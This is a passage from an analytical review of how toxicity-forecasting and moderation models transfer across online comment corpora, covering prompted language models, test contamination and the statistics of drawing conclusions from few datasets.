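Macro-F1 drops by 4 points when a model trained on Reddit is tested on Wikipedia, by 13 from Wikipedia to Reddit, and by 37 from GitHub to Reddit. The drops of 1.7% to 6.2% that Saveski and colleagues found for whole conversations are at the low end of this range. Their news and midterms datasets are also much more alike than any two of the Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub datasets.

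Thresholds account for much of the worst result, the GitHub model's Macro-F1 of 34.5 on Reddit. Half of the Reddit conversations turn hostile, so a model that gave every conversation the same answer would score 33.3. The GitHub model still ranked the conversations somewhat better than chance, with an average precision of 56.3, where guessing scores 50. The model trained on Wikipedia also did no better than guessing on Reddit by Macro-F1, but its average precision was clearly better than guessing.

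The size of the drop also depends on the rule for combining the estimates into one prediction. If a single high estimate is enough to predict hostility, the drop from Wikipedia to Reddit is 8 points instead of 13.

Average precision shows the models' losses more fairly if each score is compared with the score from guessing. On Reddit, the Wikipedia model lost about a third of the Reddit-trained model's margin over guessing, and the GitHub model lost about three fifths. On GitHub, where guessing scores 23.3, the Wikipedia and Reddit models each lost a little under half of the GitHub-trained model's margin. The Reddit model lost nothing on Wikipedia, perhaps because it had up to 11,802 training conversations, while the Wikipedia model had at most 2,508.

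By this standard, Saveski and colleagues' forecasts for whole conversations look less impressive. In the worst case, they lost about 30% to 55% of their margin, similar to what RoBERTa-large lost between very different websites. The comparison is loose because the metrics differ.

### Distance between sites and the role of wording

Yuan and colleagues also measured how far apart the corpora were by comparing word frequencies and a language model's representations of what the comments mean. GitHub was the most distant, and was slightly closer to Wikipedia than to Reddit. This broadly fits the scores, since the GitHub model did better on Wikipedia than on Reddit, and the other two models' average precision, relative to that of a model trained on the target corpus, was lowest on GitHub.

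However, three corpora give only three distances, and GitHub also has the least training data, the lowest share of hostile conversations and a different labelling procedure. Distance also can't explain why results depended on the direction of transfer, since it is the same both ways. The Reddit model did almost as well on Wikipedia as the Wikipedia model, but the Wikipedia model did much worse on Reddit than the Reddit model.

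The study's main aim was to find a model that depends less on vocabulary. A language model labelled each training comment with the speech acts it performs, such as questioning, criticising or agreeing. The forecasting models then learned both to recognise these acts and to predict hostility. One design bases its forecast on the text and the acts, and the other uses the predicted acts alone.

The second design transferred best to GitHub. After training on Wikipedia, it had a Macro-F1 of 65.5 on GitHub, compared with 59.1 for RoBERTa-large, and an average precision of 56.6, compared with 41.6. Between Wikipedia and Reddit, which use more similar language, it did slightly worse than RoBERTa-large in both directions. Ignoring most of the wording therefore seems to help only when the wording differs a lot between datasets.

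The first design did better overall. After training on GitHub, it had an average precision of 66.5 on Wikipedia, almost the same as the 66.9 it reached after training on Wikipedia itself. More source data did not always help. The design's advantage on GitHub disappeared after it trained on all 11,802 Reddit conversations, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to Reddit.

These results give some support to Saveski and colleagues' approach, since their models also receive no words. But the results do not show that structure in particular transfers well, because Yuan and colleagues tested speech acts, which their models still had to recognise from the text.

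Tran and colleagues compared 13 forecasting models without testing transfer, but their in-domain results help explain why transfer is difficult. The most accurate model was right 69% of the time on Wikipedia and 71% on the large Reddit corpus, so even a good model's accuracy can fall only about 20 points before it reaches chance. Using a threshold of 0.5 instead of tuning it lowered the accuracy of the six best models by 1.3 to 3.6 points on Reddit. The best threshold was above 0.5 in 28 of 30 runs and averaged 0.65. Because the threshold needs careful tuning even on the model's own corpus, it is unlikely to be right on another.

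When two models were retrained to read only the latest comment at each step, their accuracy fell by just 1.0 and 2.3 points. The models seem to rely mostly on the wording of single comments, which can change completely from one website to the next.

None of these grids compares one news outlet with another. A German test between reader comments on SPIEGEL Online and the Austrian newspaper Der Standard comes closer, but it classified comments by type, not toxicity. A researcher could partly fill this gap with Saveski and colleagues' data by training on the conversations around four of the five outlets, testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each outlet had been the target. If the drop between Fox News and the New York Times were as large as the drop between news and midterms, the election would explain little of the drop between news and midterms.

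## Testing language models that were trained on neither dataset

Every comparison so far has started with training a model on one labelled corpus. A moderation team can now skip that step by prompting a general language model with the team's written policy on what counts as toxic and a comment to label.

Without a source corpus there is no in-domain score, so the drop is undefined. If the model labels 80% of news comments and 74% of election comments correctly, the 6-point difference combines differences in how hard the two corpora are with differences in how well the policy fits each set of labels. The gap to the target-trained model can still be measured, because it requires only the target's test set. This gap is roughly what the team would gain over the prompted model by labelling its own comments and training a small model on them.

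The team also defines toxicity in a written policy in the prompt instead of through training labels. It can then handle concept shift by editing the policy, which takes minutes, but only if the model applies that policy instead of some notion of toxicity it picked up in training.

### Test sets that the model may have seen

Language models learn from large collections of web text, which may include public toxicity datasets with their labels. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers deliberately added test data to the training text, and the models memorised and used it. According to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025), models can also be exposed to test data later, during fine-tuning or after release.

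A model that has seen the news corpus but not the election corpus may do better on news even if the two are equally hard, so contamination can look like a difference between domains. This is difficult to check afterwards. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), the problem is worst for closed models, whose developers don't disclose the training data, and statistical tests for memorised text can be weak. The safest approach is to test on comments written after the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from, and to keep the labels private. Both corpora have to be new, because otherwise they would differ in age as well as domain.

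### An adapted procedure

1. Pick one model version with a known training cutoff, and record its settings and the dates of the run.
2. Collect news and election comments written after the cutoff, have people label them, and split each corpus into training, validation and test sets.
3. Write one shared prompt for both corpora, and one more for each corpus based on the guidelines its annotators used.
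4. Choose the wording and any threshold on validation comments only.
5. Run the shared prompt on both test sets, and each corpus's own prompt on its own test set.
6. Repeat the runs, and try a few equivalent wordings.
7. Train a small model on the target's training set and score it on the same test comments.
8. Report recall, the false-positive rate and the number of comments that the model failed to label.

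The shared prompt applies one definition of toxicity to both corpora, so any mismatch with a corpus's labels counts as error, much as it does after a poor label mapping. The separate prompts show how well the model can match each set of annotators when it is given their definition. If a corpus's own prompt removes most of the gap in performance on that corpus, the shared definition was probably the main problem.

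Step 6 replaces training with several random seeds. Step 8 matters because models sometimes refuse to label the worst comments, and leaving those comments out could make the score too high or too low.

### What older models did

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences. They combined the names of 125 groups, from religions to "woke people", with stock hateful phrases, and added positive and neutral sentences as controls. The systems were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large 24.11, DeepSeek V3, Perspective, and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. The four general language models date from 2024 and are now old.

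On the hateful sentences, mean scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Scores alone exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the systems use different thresholds. OpenAI's service seemed to flag anything above about 0.40, and Mistral's anything above 0.629. But some disagreements were too large for the thresholds to explain. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.03.

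A written policy could settle whether praise for a hate group is itself hateful. Fasching and Lelkes gave no definition because they wanted to test each system's defaults. Their results are therefore good evidence that a team shouldn't rely on those defaults, but don't show how much disagreement a policy would remove. They also had no human labels for the sentences, so they measured how much the systems disagreed, not how accurate they were.

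*Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues, 2025) does compare a language model with models trained on the target data. The task was to predict whether a moderator had deleted a comment from the newspaper Der Standard, and about half of the comments had been deleted. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, had an accuracy between 0.606 and 0.635, depending on the prompt. The best model trained on the newspaper's data, a recurrent neural network, reached 0.733.

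Much of that gap arose because the best model also used the article's title and topic, and the share of the user's earlier comments that had stayed online. With only the comment's text, the simplest recurrent network scored 0.661 and a basic word-counting classifier 0.678, against 0.632 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Der Standard also deletes comments for irrelevance or legal reasons, which a general notion of toxicity would not cover.

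Adding a summary of the forum's rules to one prompt raised recall from 72.5% to 81.6% but lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 61.3%. The published scores imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 46% to 58%. With the rules, the model flagged more comments but was no better at telling which ones the moderators had deleted.

### Newer models on news comments

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested newer models on 1.25 million comments from news sites, 7.6% of which crowdworkers had judged toxic. The models included Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, two of Anthropic's smaller models. Both answered the same question as the crowdworkers, with the same definitions. On a 5% sample, they also rated each comment from 0 to 100 under Perspective's definition. The researchers then flagged the highest-rated comments, matching the number that the crowdworkers had judged toxic. The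 last column gives Cohen's kappa for agreement with the crowdworkers.

| Labeller | Flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, crowd's question | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, crowd's question | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% | 0.23 |
| Haiku 5.5, ratings | 7.5% | 36.6% | 5.2% | 0.31 |
| Sonnet 5.5, ratings | 7.5% | 38.2% | 5.0% | 0.33 |
| Detoxify, trained on Wikipedia comments | 7.6% | 54.2% | 3.8% | 0.50 |
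| Detoxify-unbiased, trained partly on this corpus | 7.6% | 73.2% | 2.2% | 0.71 |
| One crowdworker, against the others | 10.0% | 59.5% | 6.5% | 0.43 |

When Haiku was given the crowd's question, nearly four in five of the comments it flagged were nontoxic according to the crowd. Matching the models' flag rate to the crowd's helped, but the prompted models still agreed with the crowd less than a single crowdworker did. On these comments, they also did worse than Detoxify, a small classifier trained on data from another website.

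The 0.71 in the table is probably too high, because Yue and Vance took their comments from the corpus's training file and Detoxify-unbiased may have been trained on some of them. The comparison with the Wikipedia model doesn't have this problem. If the language models had also been trained on the corpus, that would more likely have raised their scores than lowered them, so contamination is a poor explanation for their low agreement.

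Five open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, had kappas between 0.21 and 0.30 at the crowd's flag rate. The best of four prompts for Haiku, which included eight labelled examples, raised kappa only from 0.25 to 0.27, and extended thinking did no better. In related work on hate speech, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 reached high recall on random tweets only with very low precision.

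The word "you" caused some of the false positives. Haiku flagged 12% of the nontoxic comments with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more, while a single crowdworker flagged 6% and 10%. Changing "you" to "they" in harmless replies deep in a thread lowered the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%.

This could distort a comparison between news and election comments. People writing to a candidate probably say "you" more often than people discussing an article, which would raise the false-positive rate on the election corpus. A tester can check by calculating that rate separately for comments with and without "you".

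It also matters to anyone replacing Perspective in a study like Saveski and colleagues'. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often. With Haiku's labels, the share of toxic comments rose by 0.93 percentage points per level of the reply tree, while with the crowd's labels it fell by 0.12. A forecasting model could therefore learn a link between thread structure and toxicity that exists only in the automatic labels.

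### Whether the model follows the policy

Yue and Vance also compared a shared prompt with one written for the corpus. Haiku labelled Reddit and Gab posts that another team had already labelled for hate speech, once with the general toxicity question and once with a question about hate speech. The recall figures below are calculated from the published rates.

| Corpus and question | Flagged | False-positive rate | Recall |
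|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, toxicity | 47.6% | 33.1% | 95% |
| Reddit, hate speech | 14.8% | 5.8% | 44% |
| Gab, toxicity | 63.6% | 37.5% | 98% |
| Gab, hate speech | 41.0% | 12.6% | 78% |

Many of the "false positives" under the toxicity question are probably rude posts that aren't hate speech, so Haiku may have been right to call them toxic. The narrower question removed most of the false positives, but on Reddit Haiku then missed more than half of the hateful posts. Raising a threshold would also lower both the false positive rate and the share of hateful posts caught, so we can't tell from these figures whether Haiku applied the new definition or just became less willing to flag posts.

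The same hate speech question also worked much better on Gab than on Reddit, so a model with no source corpus can still perform better on some datasets than on others. The annotators had read whole conversations, while Haiku was given one post at a time, which may have hurt its performance more on Reddit.

A more direct test keeps the posts fixed and changes the policy. *Case as Judge* (2026) introduces a collection of posts from the platform RedNotes in which a policy revision changed the labels of 10,000 posts, 20% of the total. A model that perfectly reproduced the old labels would still label 80% of the posts correctly, but it would get every relabeled post wrong. Testers should therefore score the relabeled posts separately.

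Another check needs no labels. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) uses two hate speech policies, one that removes only explicit dehumanisation of protected groups and one that removes anything disrespectful. Any post that breaks the first policy also breaks the second, so a model that removes a post under the first but allows it under the second has misapplied at least one of them.

Some newer classifiers read a policy but return a probability or a choice from a list instead of free text, so researchers can calculate AUC. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two of these, Jev v1.13 and Laya v0.3, on five moderation datasets, giving them written rules, similar past decisions, or both. Jev was competitive with specialised systems, and past decisions generally improved its ability to separate harmful from harmless posts. For Laya, past decisions often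 changed how many posts it flagged without improving that ability.

For two of the datasets, OLID and HateXplain, the past decisions came from the dataset under test. A model that receives them is using that dataset's labels, even though it wasn't trained on them, so the fair comparison is with a small model trained on the same pool of labels.

### Results across several datasets

The gap on news comments doesn't hold everywhere. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, combined 36 English datasets on hate speech and related problems, and tested on 17 tasks from nine of them. They used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in three ways: with only a prompt, after training on all the datasets except the target, and after training on the target alone. They also prompted GPT-5 mini. The first five rows are the tasks that ask only whether a text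 is abusive in the dataset's sense, and the scores are Macro-F1:

| Task | Qwen3, prompt only | Qwen3, other datasets | Qwen3, target | GPT-5 mini, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18 (misogyny) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| EDOS (sexism) | 66.7 | 76.0 | 85.0 | 73.0 |
| HASOC19 (hate or offence) | 71.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 | 72.7 |
| HatEval19 (hate against women or immigrants) | 58.1 | 52.5 | 55.7 | 66.8 |
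| OffensEval20 (offence) | 80.8 | 88.8 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| Mean of these five | 67.4 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 74.6 |
| Mean of all 17 tasks, some with other metrics | 50.4 | 56.4 | 68.0 | 55.3 |

GPT-5 mini was 12.7 points behind the target-trained models over all 17 tasks, but only 2.4 points behind on the five yes-or-no tasks, and it was well ahead on HatEval19. Most of the overall gap comes from tasks where the correct answer depends on the annotators' conventions, such as sorting abuse into a dataset's own categories or marking the toxic words.

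The prompts named the categories but didn't define them, so GPT-5 mini might have done better with a written policy. Its results could also be inflated, because all of the test sets are public and years old and may have been in its training data.

A team with no labels could therefore reasonably start with a prompted model, especially for a broad yes-or-no decision. But the small gap on these tasks may not hold for the team's comments, since Haiku's and Sonnet's judgments were far from the crowd's on news sites. The results also don't cover the largest current models, so the team would have to run the comparison on its own comments.

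Training on other people's datasets raised Qwen3's average score by 6 points over prompting alone, but lowered its score on six of the 17 tasks. *xList-Hate* combines prompting with training. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it targets a protected group, and a small decision tree trained on a source corpus turns the answers into a label. This usually scored lower on the source corpus than a model fine-tuned on it, but its score dropped less on other corpora. The team could inspect the tree to see which answers led to each decision, and retrain only the tree when the policy changed.

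## How much two datasets can support

A moderation team that has measured a drop in a model's performance between news and election comments will probably want to use the result elsewhere, perhaps for the next election or on another website. The drop could mislead them because another sample of comments from the same two corpora would have given slightly different scores, and another pair of domains might have given very different ones. Collecting more comments from the same corpora helps only with the first problem.

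### Sampling error and variation between domains

Write σ for the standard error of a measured drop, which comes from testing on a limited number of conversations. Write τ for the standard deviation of the true drops across domains, meaning the drops that unlimited test sets would give. If the team averages the drops from k domains to estimate the typical drop, then

standard error of the average = √((τ² + σ²) / k)

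Suppose τ and σ are both 2 points. With one domain, the standard error is 2.8 points. Testing on 100 times as many conversations from that domain would cut σ to 0.2 points, but the standard error would only fall to 2.0. Adding a second domain with the same number of conversations as the first would also reduce the standard error to 2.0.

Bootstrap intervals from resampling conversations reflect only σ. Saveski and colleagues collected 1.18 million conversations, enough to make σ very small, but from only two domains.

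Medical researchers have measured variation between settings more often. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test, on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, of a model that predicts whether a patient with COVID-19 will die in hospital. The average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% interval for a new group of patients ran from 0.63 to 0.87. A hospital that knew only the average could not tell whether the model would work well or poorly for its own patients.

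### An interval for the next domain

Suppose a model trained on news comments loses 2 points in one new domain and 5 points in another. To keep things simple, assume that the test sets are large enough to ignore sampling error, and that drops in different domains are independent and roughly normally distributed. The mean drop is 3.5 points, and the standard deviation is

s = √((1.5² + 1.5²) / (2 − 1)) = 2.12

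The 95% margins are

for the mean: t × s / √k = 12.7 × 1.50 = 19

for a new domain: t × s × √(1 + 1/k) = 12.7 × 2.60 = 33

Here t is a multiplier from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which accounts for s being an estimate. It would be 1.96 with many domains but is 12.7 with two, because s then depends only on the 3-point difference between the two drops.

The interval for a new domain therefore runs from a gain of about 30 points to a loss of about 37. Nobody would seriously expect a gain of 30 points, so the two drops tell the team less than it knew already. More domains with the same standard deviation would help a great deal:

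| Domains tested | t | Margin for the mean drop | Margin for a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ±19.1 | ±33.0 |
| 3 | 4.30 | ±5.3 | ±10.5 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±2.6 | ±6.5 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±1.5 | ±5.0 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 0 | ±4.2 |

Adding a third domain brings the biggest improvement. The last column never falls below 4.2, because domains would still differ even if the team knew the average perfectly.

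The interval is this wide, even though the two drops are only 3 points apart, because they can be close by luck. If the true standard deviation across domains were 20 points, two randomly chosen domains would have drops within 3 points of each other about 8% of the time.

This example needs three corpora, one source and two targets. Testing in both directions between two corpora also gives two drops, but they aren't independent. If the election comments are harder to classify, the news model's drop rises and the election model's drop falls by the same amount. Both drops also depend on the same two test sets and on whatever the corpora have in common, such as the platform or the labeller. The team has therefore compared only one pair of domains, which isn't enough to estimate how much the drops vary from pair to pair.

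### What statisticians advise for two studies

Meta-analysis, the practice of combining results from several studies of one question, has the same problem. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect varies between studies, much as the true drop varies between domains. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that reporting only the average effect can be highly misleading, and propose an interval for the effect in a new study:

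average effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where τ is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects and SE is the standard error of the average. They take t from the distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, one fewer than in the calculation above. Two studies leave zero degrees of freedom, for which the t distribution doesn't exist, so the interval is undefined.

*When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the choice of k − 2 an ad hoc way to allow for uncertainty about τ. Using k − 1 would make the interval for two studies finite, but at the ±33 given above, it would be too wide to be much use. With k − 2, the interval would be about ±31 for three domains with the same spread and ±7.4 for five.

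Even a 95% prediction interval from five domains needs caution, because a team with only one interval can't tell how much it actually covers. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies. One method's 95% intervals covered about 95% of the true effects on average, even with very few studies. But with five studies that differed a lot, 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, and a few covered only 20% to 60%.

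Gonnermann, Framke and colleagues (2015), in *No solution yet for combining two independent studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, simulated pairs of studies to compare three tests of whether a treatment works on average. The fixed-effect method assumes the true effect is the same in every study, the standard random-effects method allows it to vary, and the Hartung–Knapp method also allows for uncertainty about how much it varies. I² is the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between studies. Power is the chance of detecting a treatment that raises the response rate from 20% to 30%.

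| I² | False positives, fixed effect | False positives, standard random effects | False positives, Hartung–Knapp | Power, Hartung–Knapp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 5% | 4% | 5% | 15% |
| 25% | 13% | 9% | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 41% | 22% | 5% | 7% |
| 75% | 73% | 29% | 6% | 6% |

The two older methods produce far too many false positives when the studies really differ. For toxicity models, a false positive would mean concluding that accuracy falls on average when the average drop across domains is zero. The Hartung–Knapp method avoids this problem but rarely detects a real effect. In simulations with no real differences between studies, its power rose from 15% to 50% when the researchers divided the same 480 patients among six studies instead of two.

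Gonnermann and colleagues recommend none of the three methods for a preplanned analysis of two studies, unless the analysts agree not to combine the studies if there is any sign that they differ. That condition is sensible, but two studies often show no sign of a real difference. If the true drops have a standard deviation of 4 points across domains and each measured drop has a standard error of 2, the usual test would find no significant difference in 62% of pairs, and the usual estimate of τ would be exactly zero in 35%. A team that took either result as evidence of consistent transfer would often be wrong.

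For meta-analyses of two to four studies, Higgins and colleagues suggest considering whether presenting the results separately would be more informative. That is probably best for two toxicity corpora too. Higgins and colleagues also suggest taking a plausible between-study standard deviation (τ) from similar research instead of estimating it from so few studies. The six drops among the three Portuguese social media corpora in *ToxSyn-PT* have a standard deviation of about 15 points. With that value for τ, the margin for a new domain after two tests would be 1.96 × 15 × √1.5, or about ±36 points. A team whose corpora share a labeller might argue for a τ of 5 points, which would give ±12. Because the margin depends mostly on the borrowed value, the team should state that value and explain why they chose it.

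Small meta-analyses are common. According to *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision*, 58% of the meta-analyses in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a leading collection of medical reviews, include fewer than five studies.

### Counting successes across datasets

Researchers with more than two datasets often count how many show a statistically significant result. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) shows that this count is usually too high. If two methods are equally good on each of 100 independent datasets, testing each dataset at the 5% level gives about five false successes on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.4%.

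They recommend asking whether a result holds in at least u of the N datasets. When the datasets may be dependent, the p-value for that claim is

p = (N − u + 1) × (the u-th smallest of the N p-values)

A researcher can claim u successes, where u is the largest number for which this p-value and the p-value for every smaller number are at most 0.05.

In one of Dror and colleagues' examples, models are trained on reviews of one kind of product (books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen appliances) and tested on reviews of another. The four kinds of product give 12 ordered pairs of training and test data, which Dror and colleagues treat as dependent. By simple counting, one method was significantly better than another in 10 of the 12 pairs, but the formula supported a claim about only six.

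In the moderation team's invented grid, the p-value for a drop was about 0.0001 for the news model and 0.055 for the election model. With two directions, the formula gives a p-value of 2 × 0.0001, or about 0.0002, for a drop in at least one, so the team can claim this. For a drop in both, it gives the larger of the two p-values, 0.055, which is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Either claim would cover only the datasets the team tested. Even success in all 12 directions would not show what happens with a fifth kind of product.

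### One comparison and many differences

Two datasets usually differ in many ways, so a researcher can't tell from a single drop in performance which difference caused it. Separating the effects of even two factors takes four datasets, one for each combination. *DoDo Learning* has four such datasets, made up of tweets to male footballers, female footballers, male politicians and female politicians.

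If the suspected factor varies within each corpus, researchers can try matching the corpora on it. To test the effect of speed, for instance, they could rerun the transfer test on only those midterms conversations that reached ten replies as quickly as typical news conversations. If most of the drop disappeared, speed or something closely related to it would be a likely cause.

A medical example from Van Calster and colleagues shows how much matching can reveal. A model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. When the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight and a few other respects, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. But matching works only for recorded factors, and it often leaves a small and unusual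 sample.

A second corpus is easy to collect with the program and labeller that produced the first, so pairs chosen for convenience tend to be alike. *Investigating the heterogeneity of "study twins"* (2023) examines a similar case in medicine, pairs of trials that follow a common protocol. A close match makes a comparison cleaner, but the result applies to a narrower range of domains. Saveski and colleagues' two corpora are close to twins in this sense, so the drop in performance between them is probably smaller than the drop to a typical corpus from elsewhere.

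Researchers may also choose which test to publish. Van Calster and colleagues worry that when journals require one outside test of every new model, authors will report a single favourable test.

### Sorting the claims

Two corpora are enough for some useful conclusions. In particular, one counterexample can refute a universal claim, however many domains remain untested.

| Claim | What two corpora can do | Why |
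|---|---|---|
| A model trained on these news conversations beats guessing on these midterms conversations | Support it | The test measures exactly this |
| Models like this never lose accuracy in a new domain | Refute it | One clear drop is enough |
| Models like this always need training data from the target to beat guessing | Refute it | One clear success is enough |
| The typical drop is about 4 points | Neither | One pair gives no estimate of the spread |
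| The change of topic caused the drop | Neither, unless nothing else differs | Every other difference is also a possible cause |
| The model is safe to use in a third domain | Neither | Nobody has tested it there |

Researchers often call a model "validated" after one outside test. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may wrongly take this word as approval for use. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever validated once and for all, because populations differ between places, measurement methods vary, and both change over time. A single outside test is therefore "only a snapshot". They also see no scientific basis for declaring success when AUC passes a fixed value such as 0.7 or 0.8.

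Van Calster and colleagues' argument applies well to toxicity, but it doesn't make testing pointless. They say that good results from dozens of varied locations would be reassuring, though not a guarantee of success in the next one.

Saveski and colleagues conclude that their models "make sensible out-of-domain predictions", which can mean two things. If it means that models trained on each of these corpora made useful predictions on the other, the evidence is strong for single replies. For whole conversations it is weaker but still favourable, provided that guessing scores 0.5 there. If it means that the models would do well outside their training domain in general, two corpora aren't enough to support it. They soften the claim with "suggest" but don't specify which domains it covers.

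Each group of features did about as well in the news corpus as in the midterms corpus, which the researchers take as a sign that the features "could generalize beyond these two datasets". But those results come from models trained and tested on the same corpus. They show that the same kinds of information were useful in both, which is encouraging for someone planning to train a new model on Reddit. A model already trained on news might still fail on Reddit, because the same feature can be associated with more toxicity in one dataset and less in the other.

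A more exact conclusion would name the datasets. Models trained on Twitter conversations around five large US news outlets did better than guessing on conversations around 2018 midterm candidates, and models trained on the candidate conversations did better than guessing on the news ones.

### Leaving out one outlet, candidate group or month

The same data could support a broader conclusion if researchers divided them differently. One way is to leave out each news outlet in turn, a form of the internal–external cross-validation that Van Calster and colleagues recommend. It would work like this, if the anonymised data still show which outlet each conversation belongs to:

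1. Assign each conversation to one outlet, and set aside any that mention two or more.
2. Hold back some conversations from every outlet for testing, and keep their users out of the training data.
3. Train a model on equal numbers of conversations from four outlets.
4. Test it on the held-back conversations from those four and from the fifth. The difference is the drop.
5. Train another model of the same size on all five outlets and test it on the fifth. Its advantage over the first model shows how much it helps to have seen that outlet.
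6. Repeat this until each outlet has been the fifth, and report all five results.

For forecasts about whole conversations, the researchers would also have to decide beforehand which conversations set the medians for the labels.

Suppose the five drops are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 points. Their mean is 3.6 and their standard deviation is 2.4, so the interval for a sixth outlet runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 11. That interval is still wide, but it would give an editor at another national outlet a rough idea of what to expect. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because any two of the five models share three of their four training outlets, so their results aren't fully independent.

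The interval also assumes that the sixth outlet is similar enough to be grouped with the other five. Higgins and colleagues describe this as judging that nobody could say in advance which effects will be larger. That might be reasonable for another large national outlet, but it would not be for a local newspaper, whose readers may know one another, or for a sports magazine.

Splitting the 1,430 midterm candidates into groups could provide many more tests, but only if the groups differ meaningfully. Ten random groups would have nearly the same mix of conversations, so the drops in performance would mostly reflect sampling error. Researchers could instead leave out one state, one type of office or one party at a time. Leaving out the few most famous candidates would show how far the result depends on them.

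Leaving out a month is slightly different, because the model would train on conversations from both before and after the test month. This shows whether some months are unusual. To find out how a model ages, researchers should train only on earlier months and test on each later month. They should check the predicted risks as well as the ranking of conversations. Van Calster and colleagues cite models of kidney injury, built on hospital admissions from 2003, whose AUC stayed near 0.75 until 2012 while they increasingly overestimated patients' risk. A toxicity model that aged this way would flag too many comments.

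All these tests would use Twitter data on American politics from the same year and the same collection program, with labels from Perspective that may contain the same errors throughout. Results are therefore likely to vary less between outlets or months than between domains in general.

Covering other platforms, countries or labellers requires new corpora, though these can be fairly small. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an outside test needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer class. If 5% of comments are toxic, each new domain needs 2,000 to 4,000 randomly chosen comments labelled by people. A team that can label 12,000 comments would learn more about the next domain by spreading them across three to six new domains than by adding them to the two corpora it already has.
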